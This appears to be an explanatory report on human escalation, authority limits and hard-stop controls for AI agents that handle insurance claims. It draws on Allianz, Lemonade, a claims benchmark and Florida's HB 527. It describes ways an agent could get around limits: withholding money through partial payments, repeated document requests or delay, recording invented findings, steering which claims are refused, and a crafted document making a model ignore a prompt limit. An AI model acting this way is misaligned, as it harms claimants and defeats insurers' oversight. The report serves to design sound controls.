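# Escalation to humans and fallback for AI agents that handle insurance claims

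## How an insurance claim is handled, and what an agent changes

An insurance claim is a request for payment under a policy after a loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes the insurer's job as checking whether the policy covers the loss, determining the amount, and paying or refusing the claim. Employees called claims handlers or adjusters have traditionally done this, using software to keep the file and automate the simplest steps. Insurers are now beginning to give parts of the work to AI agents. An agent is software built on a large language model (a program trained on text that can read and write ordinary language). It can plan steps and act in the insurer's systems as well as answer questions.

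An AI agent can act wrongly, so an insurer needs rules for when a person takes over. Escalation means passing a claim, or one decision in it, from the agent to a person with authority to decide. Fallback is the plan for continuing to handle claims when the agent, its model or a connected system fails or is stopped. Both depend on an off-ramp, a planned exit from automated handling that keeps the claim's file, its deadlines and the claimant's rights intact.

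### From first notice to closure

Suppose a storm cuts the power to a house in Australia. The food in the freezer spoils, and the household finds water damage in a wall. It claims AUD 400 for the food and AUD 9,000 for the wall. The policy covers storm damage but excludes gradual seepage, meaning water that gets in over weeks or months.

The claim begins with the first notice of loss, the household's first report to the insurer. According to PropertyCasualty360's *A Day in the Life of a Claim* (2013), a trade-press account, the details recorded in this conversation directly affect the outcome. If the call-taker writes "storm, water damage" and never asks when the stain first appeared, the file lacks the fact that matters most later.

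The adjuster next determines whether the policy covers the loss. In Tokio Marine HCC's published outline, *Claims process*, this step comes before liability and damages. The adjuster checks whether the policy was in force, whether it insures this kind of loss, and whether an exclusion applies. The food is covered only if the policy has a clause for spoilage after a power cut, and cover for the wall depends on what caused the damage.

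In claims work, liability can mean the policyholder's legal fault for a third party's injury or damage, or the insurer's obligation to pay the claim. The household in the example has harmed no third party, so only the insurer's liability is in question. It depends on whether the storm drove the water in or a pipe had been leaking since autumn. An assessor could also find fresh storm damage on top of old rot, in which case the insurer pays part of the AUD 9,000 and refuses the rest. A denial, a partial denial or a reduction is an adverse decision.

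Adjusters typically calculate a property loss from repair estimates, replacement costs and depreciation, according to Aceable's *What Happens During an Insurance Claim?*, a guide for new insurance agents. The insurer subtracts the deductible (in Australia, the excess) from the total. It also screens the claim for fraud, for instance by comparing the photographs with the weather record and the household's earlier claims. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, has a generative AI tool for claims that produced over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year, according to PYMNTS, but that figure does not show how many alerts were correct.

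Meanwhile the insurer holds a reserve, its estimate of what the claim will finally cost. The reserve for the storm claim might open at AUD 9,400 and fall to AUD 400 if the insurer refuses the wall. A single reserve hardly matters, but IRMI's *The Claim Function and Best Practices* points out that across a whole book of policies, a large variation between reserves and final cost is the difference between profit and loss. An agent that adjusts the reserve slightly wrongly on every claim can therefore do real damage even if it makes no payments.

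If the household accepts the offer, the insurer pays and closes the file. If the household disputes the amount, the two sides may negotiate, or go to appraisal, mediation or court. After paying, the insurer may seek to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a right known as subrogation. For storm damage, that could be a roofer who had left tiles loose. PYMNTS also reports that Swiss Re's tool identified hundreds of recovery opportunities that human adjusters had missed.

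### Rules, assistants and agents

Insurers automated parts of this sequence long before language models. Salesforce's *Dig into the First Notice of Loss*, documentation for a widely sold claims product, describes a typical flow: fetch the policy data, take the basic details, verify cover, take further details, create the claim and evaluate the rules. Salesforce's *Learn How to Manage a Claim* explains that the same product can automatically open the separate coverages under a claim according to product rules. A rule of this type could settle the spoiled food claim by paying it if the network operator confirms the outage, the policy includes food cover and the amount is under AUD 500. Handling a claim from notice to payment with no human decision is called straight-through processing, and it doesn't require AI.

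Fixed rules are useful because they give the same result for the same inputs and stop when a case has no rule written for it. But they can't determine from a plumber's letter whether "long-standing damp behind the skirting" amounts to gradual seepage.

An assistant built on a language model can read the letter, summarise the file or draft a reply, and a person then decides what to send. An older system divided the work in a similar way. *LLMs and Agentic AI in Insurance Decision-Making* (Hill, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Fukoku Mutual, a Japanese life insurer, used IBM's Watson software to evaluate medical certificates and calculate payouts, while a person signed off every claim.

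Agents differ because they choose the next step and carry it out. In the design that Hill and colleagues describe, a central controller breaks a request into sub-goals, passes each to a specialised agent with its own tools, checks the results and repeats the process until it has a result to return. On the storm claim, such a system might look up the outage, fetch the policy wording, ask the household for photographs, read the plumber's letter, decide that it needs a second opinion, and later enter a payment instruction. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, which makes agents useful on untidy claims but also means an insurer can't learn what the agent will do by reading a list of branches.

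Insurers therefore have to limit the agent from outside. An authority limit defines what the agent may decide or do alone, by type of decision, amount and line of business. A limit is a hard stop if the insurer enforces it in program code that the language model cannot override, such as a payment system that rejects any instruction from the agent to pay more than AUD 500. A prompt that tells the agent to "never pay more than AUD 500" is not a hard stop, because the model may misread it or a cleverly worded document may cause the model to ignore it.

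### Approving each decision, or supervising many

"Human oversight" can mean approval, where a person must sign off on every decision before it takes effect, or supervision, where the agent proceeds by itself while a person watches many claims and can step in. The difference matters in practice when the person does nothing. The letter refusing the AUD 9,000 then stays in a queue if it needs approval, whereas a supervised agent sends it.

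Approval is slow, especially when claims surge after a catastrophe, and it encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. A reviewer who approves 200 decisions a day is nominally in charge of them all but may not check each one properly. Supervision scales better, but it works only if the right claims reach the supervisor and the handover file (what the reviewer receives on escalation) contains enough information to decide them properly.

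European insurers say they mostly require human approval. Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, report that keeping a human in the loop remains a core principle and that insurers have limited appetite for letting agents deal with customers unsupervised. Cavadini and Bassi, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Insurance Analytics*, expect guardrails, thresholds and escalation rules that determine when the AI runs alone to replace item-by-item review. They work for WTW, a consultancy that sells insurance software, and their examples come from pricing and portfolio analysis. It is easier to write a threshold that flags a sudden jump in claim frequency than one that flags a misreading of a plumber's letter.

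### What can go wrong, and what the insurer can put right

The table lists five errors that might occur in the storm claim. The entries are inferences from how claims work, not counts of real cases.

| Error | In the storm claim | Who is harmed | When it surfaces | Can the insurer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread document | Agent reads a AUD 9,000 repair quote as AUD 900 | Household; the insurer, if the slip runs the other way | Within days if the household compares quote and payment; an overpayment may wait for an audit | Yes, with a top-up; an overpayment is harder |
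| Wrong policy version | Agent applies last year's wording, which had no food cover | Household, and others on the new wording | When somebody opens the current policy, often after a complaint | Yes for one claim; for a batch, the insurer must first find them all |
| Invented fact | Agent records a finding of long-term damp that no plumber made | Household | When the household asks for the plumber's report, or never | The decision, yes; copies of the false statement in other files are hard to trace |
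| Wrong tool call | Agent pays the AUD 400 twice, or sends a denial in place of a request for photographs | Insurer for the payment, household for the letter | At the next reconciliation of payments; on arrival of the letter | Only by a further step, such as a refund request or a corrected letter |
| Missed exclusion | Agent pays AUD 9,000 for a slow leak | Insurer, and other policyholders through premiums | Seldom before an audit | In part, if the insurer can recover the money |

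Much of the last column consists of compensating actions, which are later steps that offset an earlier one that can't be undone. For example, the insurer can ask for a payment back. A worse problem, shown in the fourth column, is that several of these mistakes can remain silent errors, which are wrong outcomes that complaints and appeals don't reveal because nobody disputes them.

Wrongly refusing a claim can do more harm than overpaying one. If the agent pays for a leak that the policy excludes, the insurer loses at most AUD 9,000, spread over a large pool of premiums. If the agent wrongly refuses storm damage, one household bears the loss. That household may not have AUD 9,000 to spare, and the loss grows while the wall stays wet.

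Overpayments and wrongful refusals are also discovered in different ways. The household has no reason to report an overpayment, but the insurer holds the file and can sample paid claims at any time. The household learns of a refusal at once but may not realize it is wrong, and may well accept the insurer's word when a formal letter says "gradual seepage". The error then goes unnoticed unless the insurer also samples its refusals.

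An insurer that overpays a claim can try to recover the money or write it off. It can pay a wrongly refused claim late, perhaps with interest, but the household will still have spent months in a damp house. By then they may also have thrown out the spoiled food and replastered the wall, removing the evidence.

Overpayment is still harmful, because small errors add up. 1,000 mistaken food payments cost AUD 400,000, and people who discover that an agent pays any claim below a certain figure will send it more of them. Even so, the insurer can notice such a pattern and absorb the loss, which a household whose claim is refused cannot do.

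*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, tested six language models on 3,780 motor, property and health claims. Each claim involves about 23 true-or-false judgements on average. These are used to answer three larger questions about eligibility, cause and cover, and then to reach a decision and an amount. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74.23% to 80.19% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 47.54% to 73.15%. Four claims experts, working on a sample of about a tenth of the case families, averaged 96.79% on the decision.

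Small errors accumulate over the chain of judgements in a claim. The best model got 95.48% of single judgements right, but it got every judgement in a claim right only 36.90% of the time. If errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 35% (0.9548²³). All six models did worst on event and causation, with 70.21% to 75.58% correct. Whether a storm or seepage caused the damage is a question of this kind.

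In 48.20% to 67.49% of cases, depending on the model, the decision on whether to pay was correct but at least one judgement behind it was wrong. An insurer that checks only outcomes would miss these errors, including those that lead to a wrong refusal on the next claim.

These numbers call for caution because GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the models tested, generated the synthetic case files, though using a second set from a DeepSeek model changed decision accuracy by no more than 1.09 percentage points. Real files are also messier. The models had no tools, so the results don't cover wrong tool calls. The headline accuracy also gives wrongful refusals and wrongful payments equal weight, which insurers should not do, for the reasons above.

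### How far insurers have gone

The broadest survey is the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor. It covers 347 companies in 25 countries. About 65% already used generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. EIOPA's own summary (2026) classes 64% of the reported uses as back-office tools, such as extracting data from invoices, and 36% as customer-facing. Inaccurate output was the risk insurers named most often.

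DLA Piper classes 84 of the 957 uses, or about 9%, as agentic. Of these, 49 face customers and 35 are in the back office, and they are mostly at an early stage. Examples already in production include chatbots that give information about claims and systems that summarise calls, which are closer to assistants than to agents as defined above. Insurers expected wider use in claims, underwriting and fraud detection in three to five years.

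Vendors' surveys since then show that insurers' ambitions for AI exceed their use of it. Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026) reports a finding by Sapiens, an insurance software company, that 87% of insurers treat agentic AI as a priority and 16% have adopted it. In a study that the vendor mea Platform commissioned from the research firm ISG, fewer than 1% of insurers had AI executing defined processes end to end, and 86% of respondents wanted consequential decisions to stay with people (mea Platform's *Insurers Are Ready to Hand Repeatable Work to AI*). Both companies can use this gap as a sales argument, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion.

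Individual companies report much higher rates of automation. Hill and colleagues write that Naked Insurance, in South Africa, completes about 60% of claims end to end and settles simple ones in under 15 minutes. They also report that Shift Technology, a French vendor, claims 97% straight-through automation. These figures come from the companies and don't show how hard the claims were or how many of the outcomes were correct.

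The newest official figures come from a survey of 196 firms across UK finance, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Among the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), which cautions that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector. This figure isn't directly comparable with EIOPA's 9%, which is a share of uses, not firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

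## Which decisions the agent may take alone

An insurer that lets an agent make any payments has to write down the limits of that permission. Insurers have long done this for their own staff. A new underwriter (the employee who decides which risks to insure) may be good at analysing a risk but still lack the authority to commit the company to it. *How Autonomous Is Your AI?*, an article by the advisory firm Datos Insights, uses this comparison to explain the second of five levels of autonomy for insurance AI.

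At level one, the software makes suggestions when a person asks. At level two, it plans a sequence of steps, but a person must approve each consequential one. At level three, it carries out the steps itself within set boundaries and escalates anything outside them. At level four, it runs a whole domain while a person watches. Datos Insights regards level five, at which the system sets its own subgoals, as largely theoretical in a regulated industry. It recommends choosing the level by type of decision. An insurer might, for example, let software settle car-glass claims at level three but keep mid-sized commercial property claims at level two. Even a single claim can need more than one level, such as one that includes both spoiled food and a damp wall.

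### Four questions behind a limit

An insurer can set the agent's limit for each decision by considering what the agent would decide, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the decision, and how soon someone would notice an error.

The limit should apply to each decision, not to the whole claim. If the insurer looks only at the total, AUD 9,400 exceeds the agent's limit, and the household has to wait for its food payment until somebody has inspected the wall. The agent also needs separate limits for paying and refusing, even when the amount is AUD 400 in both cases.

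The amount on the claim form is also a poor guide to what is at stake, because an agent repeats its mistakes. Suppose that after a storm it handles 400 food claims a day, wrongly pays one in ten, and loses AUD 250 each time. The total loss is:

loss = claims per day × share wrongly paid × average loss × days until someone notices

In this invented example, the insurer loses 400 × 0.10 × AUD 250, or AUD 10,000 a day. The loss reaches AUD 140,000 if the finance team spots the pattern after two weeks, and AUD 900,000 if nobody looks until an audit after 90 days. A limit of AUD 500 per payment would not prevent this, so the insurer also needs a limit on the daily total. The agent pays out about AUD 100,000 a day if it approves everything. A daily cap of AUD 150,000 would stop it if it began paying every claim twice, but would not catch the loss on one claim in ten. Honest claims after a larger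 storm would also reach the cap, so somebody must have the authority to raise it at short notice.

The table applies the four questions to the storm claim. The limits are illustrative, and another insurer might reasonably choose different ones.

| Decision | What is at stake | Can the insurer undo it? | When an error would surface | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the AUD 400 for food in full | The insurer's money | Partly, by asking for it back | At reconciliation or an audit | Agent, up to AUD 500 |
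| Refuse or reduce the food payment | The household's money | Yes, by paying late | Perhaps never | Person |
| Pay the AUD 9,000 for the wall in full | The insurer's money | Partly | Seldom before an audit | Person |
| Refuse or reduce the water claim | AUD 9,000 and months in a damp house | The money, but not the months | Perhaps never | Person |
| Ask for photographs or a plumber's report | A few days, more if the agent keeps asking | No | When the household complains | Agent, twice at most |
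| Mark the claim as possible fraud | Delay, and the household's reputation | Hard once the mark reaches other files | Perhaps never | Agent may mark it; a person decides what follows |

A person makes both decisions about the wall. The agent cannot approve the payment because of its size, though the insurer could raise the agent's limit later if a long record of correct small payments justified it. That record would not justify letting the agent refuse or reduce the claim, because it is little evidence that the agent would make those decisions well.

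### Two rules inside Allianz

The German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle food claims of just this kind, up to AUD 500. In Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the company illustrates it with Laura, a customer in Adelaide who loses AUD 250 of food in a 20-hour power cut and claims online. Seven agents then work on her claim:

1. The planner agent starts the workflow.
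2. The cyber agent oversees it to keep the data secure.
3. The coverage agent checks that her policy covers food spoiled in severe weather.
4. The weather agent confirms that a weather event matches the claim.
5. The fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
6. The payout agent works out the amount and reports it to the planner.
7. The audit agent reviews the process, summarises what the other agents decided and passes the summary to a person.

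A person makes the payment decision. Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, says that "payout decisions are never automated". This arrangement is level two on the Datos Insights scale, despite the number of agents.

According to Allianz, less than five minutes pass between Laura's filing and the final human review. These claims used to take four days or more because staff gave priority to complex losses after a catastrophe. They now take a day or a few hours, and Allianz reports an 80% reduction in processing and settlement time. Since the agents finish within five minutes, most of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for the reviewer and the payment. Allianz accepts that wait on claims where it has little to lose, judged by the four questions.

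It is less clear whether the rule still applies in that form. Allianz's later account of the same system, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, but doesn't mention a person approving every payment. Allianz may have relaxed the rule or may just have described it less precisely. The difference matters a lot for the insurer's exposure, because under the later description a food payment could go out without anyone looking at it.

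The figures don't quite match either. In the later account, processing time falls from around seven days to less than one, a cut of more than 85%, and AUD 500 is the maximum that customers request in 95% of cases. All of these numbers are Allianz's own, and Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says*, from the Australian trade press, calls Nemo a pilot and repeats the company's figures without checking them independently. Allianz reports speed in both accounts but not how often the reviewer disagreed with the agents, which would be better evidence on whether to give the agents authority to pay.

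When a pet insurance customer in Germany uploads a vet's invoice, Allianz's software extracts the text, and AI models validate fields such as the invoice date and policy number and compare them with the policy. If the system is uncertain, the case goes to staff. Allianz reports that 49.7% of these claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. Simple claims were paid within a few hours, or within four hours according to the company announcement in City AM's *Allianz and Anthropic Forge Global Partnership to Advance Responsible AI in Insurance*.

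In Nemo as Allianz first described it, a person decides every food claim, however confident the agents are, whereas a pet claim reaches a person only if the software is uncertain. The pet rule removes more work, but it depends on the software being uncertain when it is wrong. If a model misreads an invoice with full confidence, the rule doesn't send the claim to a person. Allianz doesn't break the 49.7% down into full payments, reductions and refusals, so it is unclear from the figure whether the software ever refuses a vet's bill without human review.

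Allianz gives no reason for treating the two products differently. It may be because a vet's invoice comes from a third party and has standard fields, while the value of a freezer's contents depends mostly on what the customer reports. Nemo was also the company's first use of agents, so a cautious start makes sense.

Allianz gives AI still less authority in Austrian motor claims, where its Allianz Insurance Copilot has assisted adjusters since 2024, but it plans to give AI more. The announcement in City AM of its partnership with the AI developer Anthropic describes agents for motor and health claims in which employees take over "especially in sensitive or very complex cases". This promise is much looser than the one Janssen made about Nemo. An insurer would have to define "sensitive" before anyone could test whether the agents handed over those cases.

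### Does Lemonade leave denials to people?

Lemonade, an American insurer built around automation, appears to let its software pay claims but not refuse them. According to its customer page, the AI pays a claim in seconds if the system approves it instantly, and otherwise hands the claim to a team of people.

In 2021, a Lemonade tweet about reading "non-verbal cues" in customers' claim videos caused an outcry. The company replied in a blog post, "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims" (Lemonade, 2021). Its reasons were that AI is non-deterministic (the same input can produce different outputs) and has shown bias across communities. Fortune (2021) reported the denial.

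Lemonade's current filing, its annual report for 2025, makes the pledge less clear. Lemonade states that its claims bot, AI Jim, takes the first notice of loss 96% of the time and that roughly 55% of claims were automated. The bot assigns claims that it is "not authorized to settle", or that raise concerns, to human experts according to their specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. This fits the pledge, but in the same filing Lemonade also describes claims as "often paid or declined through our claims bot, AI Jim, within seconds".

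A person can hardly review a claim within seconds. A fixed rule in ordinary code may issue those refusals, for example when the policy has lapsed, and Lemonade may not count such a rule as AI, or the filing's sentence may just be imprecisely worded. The filing does not confirm that Lemonade leaves every denial to a person. Anyone who cites the company as proof that leaving denials to people works should ask it which claims the bot declines and how.

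### How an insurer enforces the limit

The weakest way to enforce a limit is an instruction to the model, such as "refer all refusals to a colleague". It is easy to write and can express fine distinctions but, like any prompt, it can't guarantee that the model will comply.

Permissions on tools are stronger, because an agent can act only through its tools, which are functions that the insurer's software lets it call. For the storm claim, the insurer might provide tools to look up the policy, request documents and propose a payment, but no tool to issue a refusal. Any tool with a broad purpose weakens this control. An agent that can send free-text emails can tell the household that "gradual seepage is not covered", which most people would read as a denial. The insurer can restrict the agent to approved templates, or have a person approve any message that discusses cover before it goes out.

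A hard stop goes further by checking the action itself. The payment system, not the model, might apply this test to every instruction it receives from the agent:

```
Pay without a person only if
  the claim is for spoiled food, and
  the network operator confirms the outage, and
  payment = amount claimed - excess, and
  payment <= AUD 500, and
  no earlier payment exists for this loss, and
  today's automatic payments + this payment <= daily cap.
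Otherwise send the claim to a person.
```

The third condition prevents the agent from quietly paying less than the household asked for. The excess is a fixed sum in the policy, so code can subtract it. Any other deduction, such as a lower value for old food, requires judgement and goes to a person.

*Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) presents a prototype that uses hard stops to control the order of work. The prototype handles commercial underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure a business and at what price, but a claims system could use the same structure. Eleven AI agents work along a fixed graph, with a compliance check between the agents that assess risk and the agent that sets the price. The pricing agent can run only if the check returns "pass". A "fail" goes to a person. A "conflict" leads to one automated retry with a fuller prompt, and the case goes to a person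 if the result is still not a pass.

The prototype has ten compliance rules, six of them hard stops written in ordinary Python code. One hard stop applies to any driver with two or more major violations in three years. In a test case, a courier firm's main driver had three, including drunk driving. The code sent the file to an underwriter with the rule, the evidence and a recommendation to decline, and the pricing agent never ran. Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was given the case in a single prompt. It missed the violations in the free text and quoted a premium of USD 5,200. A third system, which checked compliance only at the end, caught the problem after pricing the policy.

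The cap on retries matters because each retry is another chance for a wrong pass. If a model wrongly returned a pass one time in ten, and the software kept asking until it got one, it would get a wrong pass within ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With only one retry, that falls to 19%.

Singh and Bhowmick tested 20 synthetic cases. Their system got all six hard-stop cases right, against five for the single prompt, but overall it got 14 right and the single prompt got 15. It did worst on decisions that relied on a smaller local model's judgement, getting two of six right on cases that called for a warning and two of four on low-confidence cases. It took 269 seconds per case, against six for the single prompt. One expert set all the correct answers, and the external databases were stand-ins that returned random data. The results are weak evidence for the overall design,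 but they illustrate that code reliably enforces rules that programmers can state exactly and doesn't help with other decisions.

Even a hard stop can fail if a model supplies the facts. In the prototype, a language model extracts the number of violations from the application, so the code would let the courier pass if the model recorded one violation instead of three. The paper describes this as the only way its hard stops can fail, and a planned change would make the rules read verified data instead. The storm claim has the same weakness. If the agent labels a claim for a ruined carpet as "spoiled food", the claim wrongly meets the first condition. A misread document still cannot cause a payment above AUD 500, because that limit applies to the amount the payment system is about to send. An insurer should therefore take each fact in the test from the most reliable source it has, such as the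 policy database or the network operator, and rely on the agent's reading only where there is no other source.

### Pay automatically, never deny automatically

Many insurers summarise their limits as a rule that software may approve a claim but only a person may refuse one. The argument for this rule is that a wrong refusal tends to do more harm than a wrong payment and is harder to discover. American health insurance gives some idea of how many refusals can be wrong. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* cites an 82% overturn rate for appealed refusals of advance approval in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public scheme for older people. It adds that many wrongful denials stand, partly because confusing letters discourage appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 82% isn't an error rate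 for all refusals. It also predates the wide use of AI. Some statutes now require a person to make certain denials, whatever the insurer's own rule.

As usually worded, though, the rule leaves an agent several ways to withhold money without formally denying a claim. The most obvious is a partial payment. If the agent pays AUD 250 on the AUD 400 food claim, the software records an automatic payment and the household loses AUD 150. The payment test prevents this by requiring the agent to pay the full amount or hand the claim to a human.

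Requests for documents are harder to control, because each one is reasonable by itself. The agent asks for photographs of the food, then receipts, then clearer photographs, until the household gives up on its AUD 400 claim without anyone having refused it. Delay alone can have the same effect. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) notes that prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval of treatment, can delay necary care as well as deny it, and lists declines in health among the harms. An insurer can count the requests, as in the table above, and send a claim to a person if it is still undecided, say, ten days after first notice, whatever the agent is waiting for.

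A claimant can also get stuck before reaching anyone with authority. Dimension Labs' *Omni-Channel Intelligence Report*, a vendor's analysis of Lemonade's customer reviews and chats, examined 623 chat sessions. No person took over in 88% of them. Dimension Labs judged that the AI had resolved only 70% of all sessions, and that 18% were dead ends where no person took over, including chats in which customers asked for one. Customer-service teams usually count a chat as a success if no person takes over, so an insurer that uses this measure will record those dead ends as successes. The vendor has an interest in finding such problems, and not every chat concerned a claim.

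Even if a person signs every refusal, the agent can influence who is refused. The American health insurers UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna all say that AI does not deny care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter accepts that this is technically true but argues that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter works for Ensemble Health Partners, which manages billing for hospitals and doctors, so she speaks for the other side of these disputes, but her argument still holds. Suppose an agent pays 700 of 1,000 claims at once and sends the other 300 to staff, who refuse 60. All 60 refusals come from the group that the agent selected. If it sends staff more of the claims with handwritten letters or imperfect English, the households who write them will receive more refusals, although a person made each decision. Insurers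 can look for this by comparing who gets paid at once with who has to wait, and by adding some claims that the agent would have paid to the reviewers' queue without marking them.

Insurers' main objection is that the rule invites fraud, such as a false claim for AUD 490 after every storm. Whether fraud losses would exceed the saving from skipping human review depends on the size of the payment. If a review costs AUD 25, it pays for itself when the share of claims that only a person would recognise as false, multiplied by the average payment, exceeds AUD 25. The break-even share is 10% for food claims averaging AUD 250 and under 0.3% for an AUD 9,000 wall. This is a good argument for paying small claims automatically but not large ones. However, dishonest claimants respond to the rule, so the share may be much higher a year after launch than it was before.

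The objection is weaker against a careful version of the rule, which never requires the agent to pay. If a claim looks doubtful, the agent can hold it and pass it to a person. Lemonade described such an arrangement in 2021, in which its facial recognition software flagged claims by the same person under different identities and human investigators reviewed them. The company also asks claimants to record a video and sign an honesty pledge, which it believes reduces lying. An insurer can also limit each household to one automatic payment per storm and send a random share of small claims to staff, so that no claimant can count on being paid without human review. Claims flagged for fraud need the same deadline as other claims, so that honest ones don't go unanswered.

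Sending every refusal to a person also delays claimants. A household whose policy plainly has no food cover would be better off with a quick, clear refusal than a week's wait, and reviewers who spend their days confirming obvious refusals may stop reading them. Fixed code could refuse the obvious cases, as Lemonade's may already do, but it could also refuse a valid claim if the agent had opened last year's policy wording and found no food cover there. An insurer that wants faster refusals could have the agent assemble the policy and draft the letter, and have a person check the one fact on which the refusal depends.

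## Where the law requires a human decision

Insurers can't always choose whether to let software refuse a claim. Several American states require a person to make the decision before a health insurer denies care, and legislators have proposed similar rules for home and motor claims. Data protection law in the EU and the UK relies more on the claimant's right to have a person review an automated decision. A household claiming for a damp wall would therefore have different protection in Florida, Germany and England.

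### Florida's House Bill 527

Florida's House Bill 527 is the most detailed American proposal to cover property claims. Its sponsor was Representative Hillary Cassel, a lawyer who represents policyholders. The House passed it 108–0 on 5 March 2026, but it and its Senate companion died on 13 March, the House bill in the Senate Rules Committee, according to the Florida Senate's official bill history, *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). An earlier version failed in 2025, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 794* (2025). The text is still useful for designing a protocol because it specifies what the reviewer has to do.

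The final version, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), has near-identical parts for workers' compensation carriers, insurers in general, and health maintenance organisations, which provide medical care for a prepaid fee. The general part applies to most insurers authorised in Florida, including home and motor insurers. It excludes reinsurance, title insurance and a few other lines, according to the House's staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026).

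Under the bill, a person had to make any decision to deny a claim, deny part of it or reduce the payment. An agent could have paid the AUD 400 food claim in full by itself, but it could not have paid AUD 250 and closed the file. It could still have asked for a third set of photographs, because the bill contained no rule on delay.

The person had to be a "qualified human professional", meaning someone with authority under the Florida Insurance Code to adjust or deny that particular claim. If AI had assisted with the claim, this person had to do three things before refusing or reducing it:

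1. Analyse the facts and the policy terms independently of any AI system.
2. Review the accuracy of the system's output.
3. Determine that the policy does not require the payment, or that the insurer should reduce it.

Independent analysis is the hardest requirement to meet. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of the plumber's letter has not analysed the facts independently, so the handover file would need to include the letter itself, the photographs and the policy wording. The bill did not specify whether the reviewer had to form a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. An insurer could make a stronger case that it complied by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision.

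The insurer also had to record the reviewer's name, title, business address and unique identifier, the date and time of the decision, and the basis for it, including any information the AI provided. The denial letter had to give contact details and the reviewer's identifier instead of their name, and state that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. The insurer's claims manual had to explain how it used AI and how it complied. The date and time may matter most to an examiner. If one identifier appears beside 40 refusals in ten minutes, the reviewer spent an average of 15 seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to analyse a policy.

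An earlier version of the bill also covered any "algorithm". A committee removed the word to make clear that the bill concerned claim decisions and not underwriting or general technology, according to Healthesystems' *Florida Advances AI Oversight in Insurance and Work Comp Claims* (2026), a vendor's summary. Even with the word removed, fixed code probably can't refuse a claim on a lapsed policy by itself, because a separate sentence that doesn't mention AI requires a qualified person to make every denial or reduction. The deletion more likely affects how much that person has to do when fixed code is used, since the three duties apply only when an AI or machine learning system has assisted.

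Insurers' trade groups opposed the bill. Robert Passmore of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told a House subcommittee that limits on AI could slow claims and that AI can help reduce errors, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025). The industry also argued that Florida law already governs fair claims handling, according to Saunders's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025). Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, said in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) that the extra documentation, disclosure and manual review would reduce AI's efficiency benefits and could raise costs for businesses. Other opponents warned of duplicate reviews and suggested a broader study first.

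Supporters replied that the bill let insurers keep using AI to process claims and even to recommend denials. Cassel argued that "No Floridian should ever have a claim denied based solely on an automated output." She also cited reports that most of UnitedHealthcare's AI-assisted denials contained errors. This is second-hand evidence from health insurance and is of little use for judging storm damage claims. Groups representing hospitals and doctors backed her, but their members submit claims and so have their own interest in the bill.

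The objection about speed matters little for claims that the insurer pays in full, because the bill did not apply to them. It is correct for refusals, since a person has to repeat work the agent has already done. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 claims and proposes to refuse 60. If independent analysis takes 40 minutes a claim, reviewing the refusals takes 40 hours of skilled work, compared with five hours if a reviewer spends five minutes confirming each one. The extra 35 hours are worth paying for if the longer review catches enough wrong refusals, but neither side's reported arguments included an estimate of how many it would catch.

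The industry's argument about existing law is only partly right. General claims rules do apply, and property insurers must already keep a claims manual, but according to the staff analysis, the Florida Insurance Code does not regulate insurers' use of AI. Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, took a middle position. He wanted disclosure, auditing and a person in the loop who understands the system, and left the decision on stricter limits to the legislature.

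### Health insurance laws already passed

States have been more willing to legislate on health insurance. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes a series of 2026 laws on insurers' use of AI in claims and prior authorization. Most concern medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs the treatment.

California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025 (Macasero, 2025, *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*). It applies to health plans and health insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software to review medical necessity. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual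 circumstances. The insurer must disclose its use of the software in its written policies and keep the software open to inspection.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, covers prior authorization and claims that an insurer wants to deny as medically unnecessary. A licensed medical professional makes the final decision, according to *New Arizona law bars AI from final say in denials*, from Becker's. The insurer's medical director must review each of these denials individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. To prove compliance, an insurer would need to show which director reviewed each denial and what evidence that director had.

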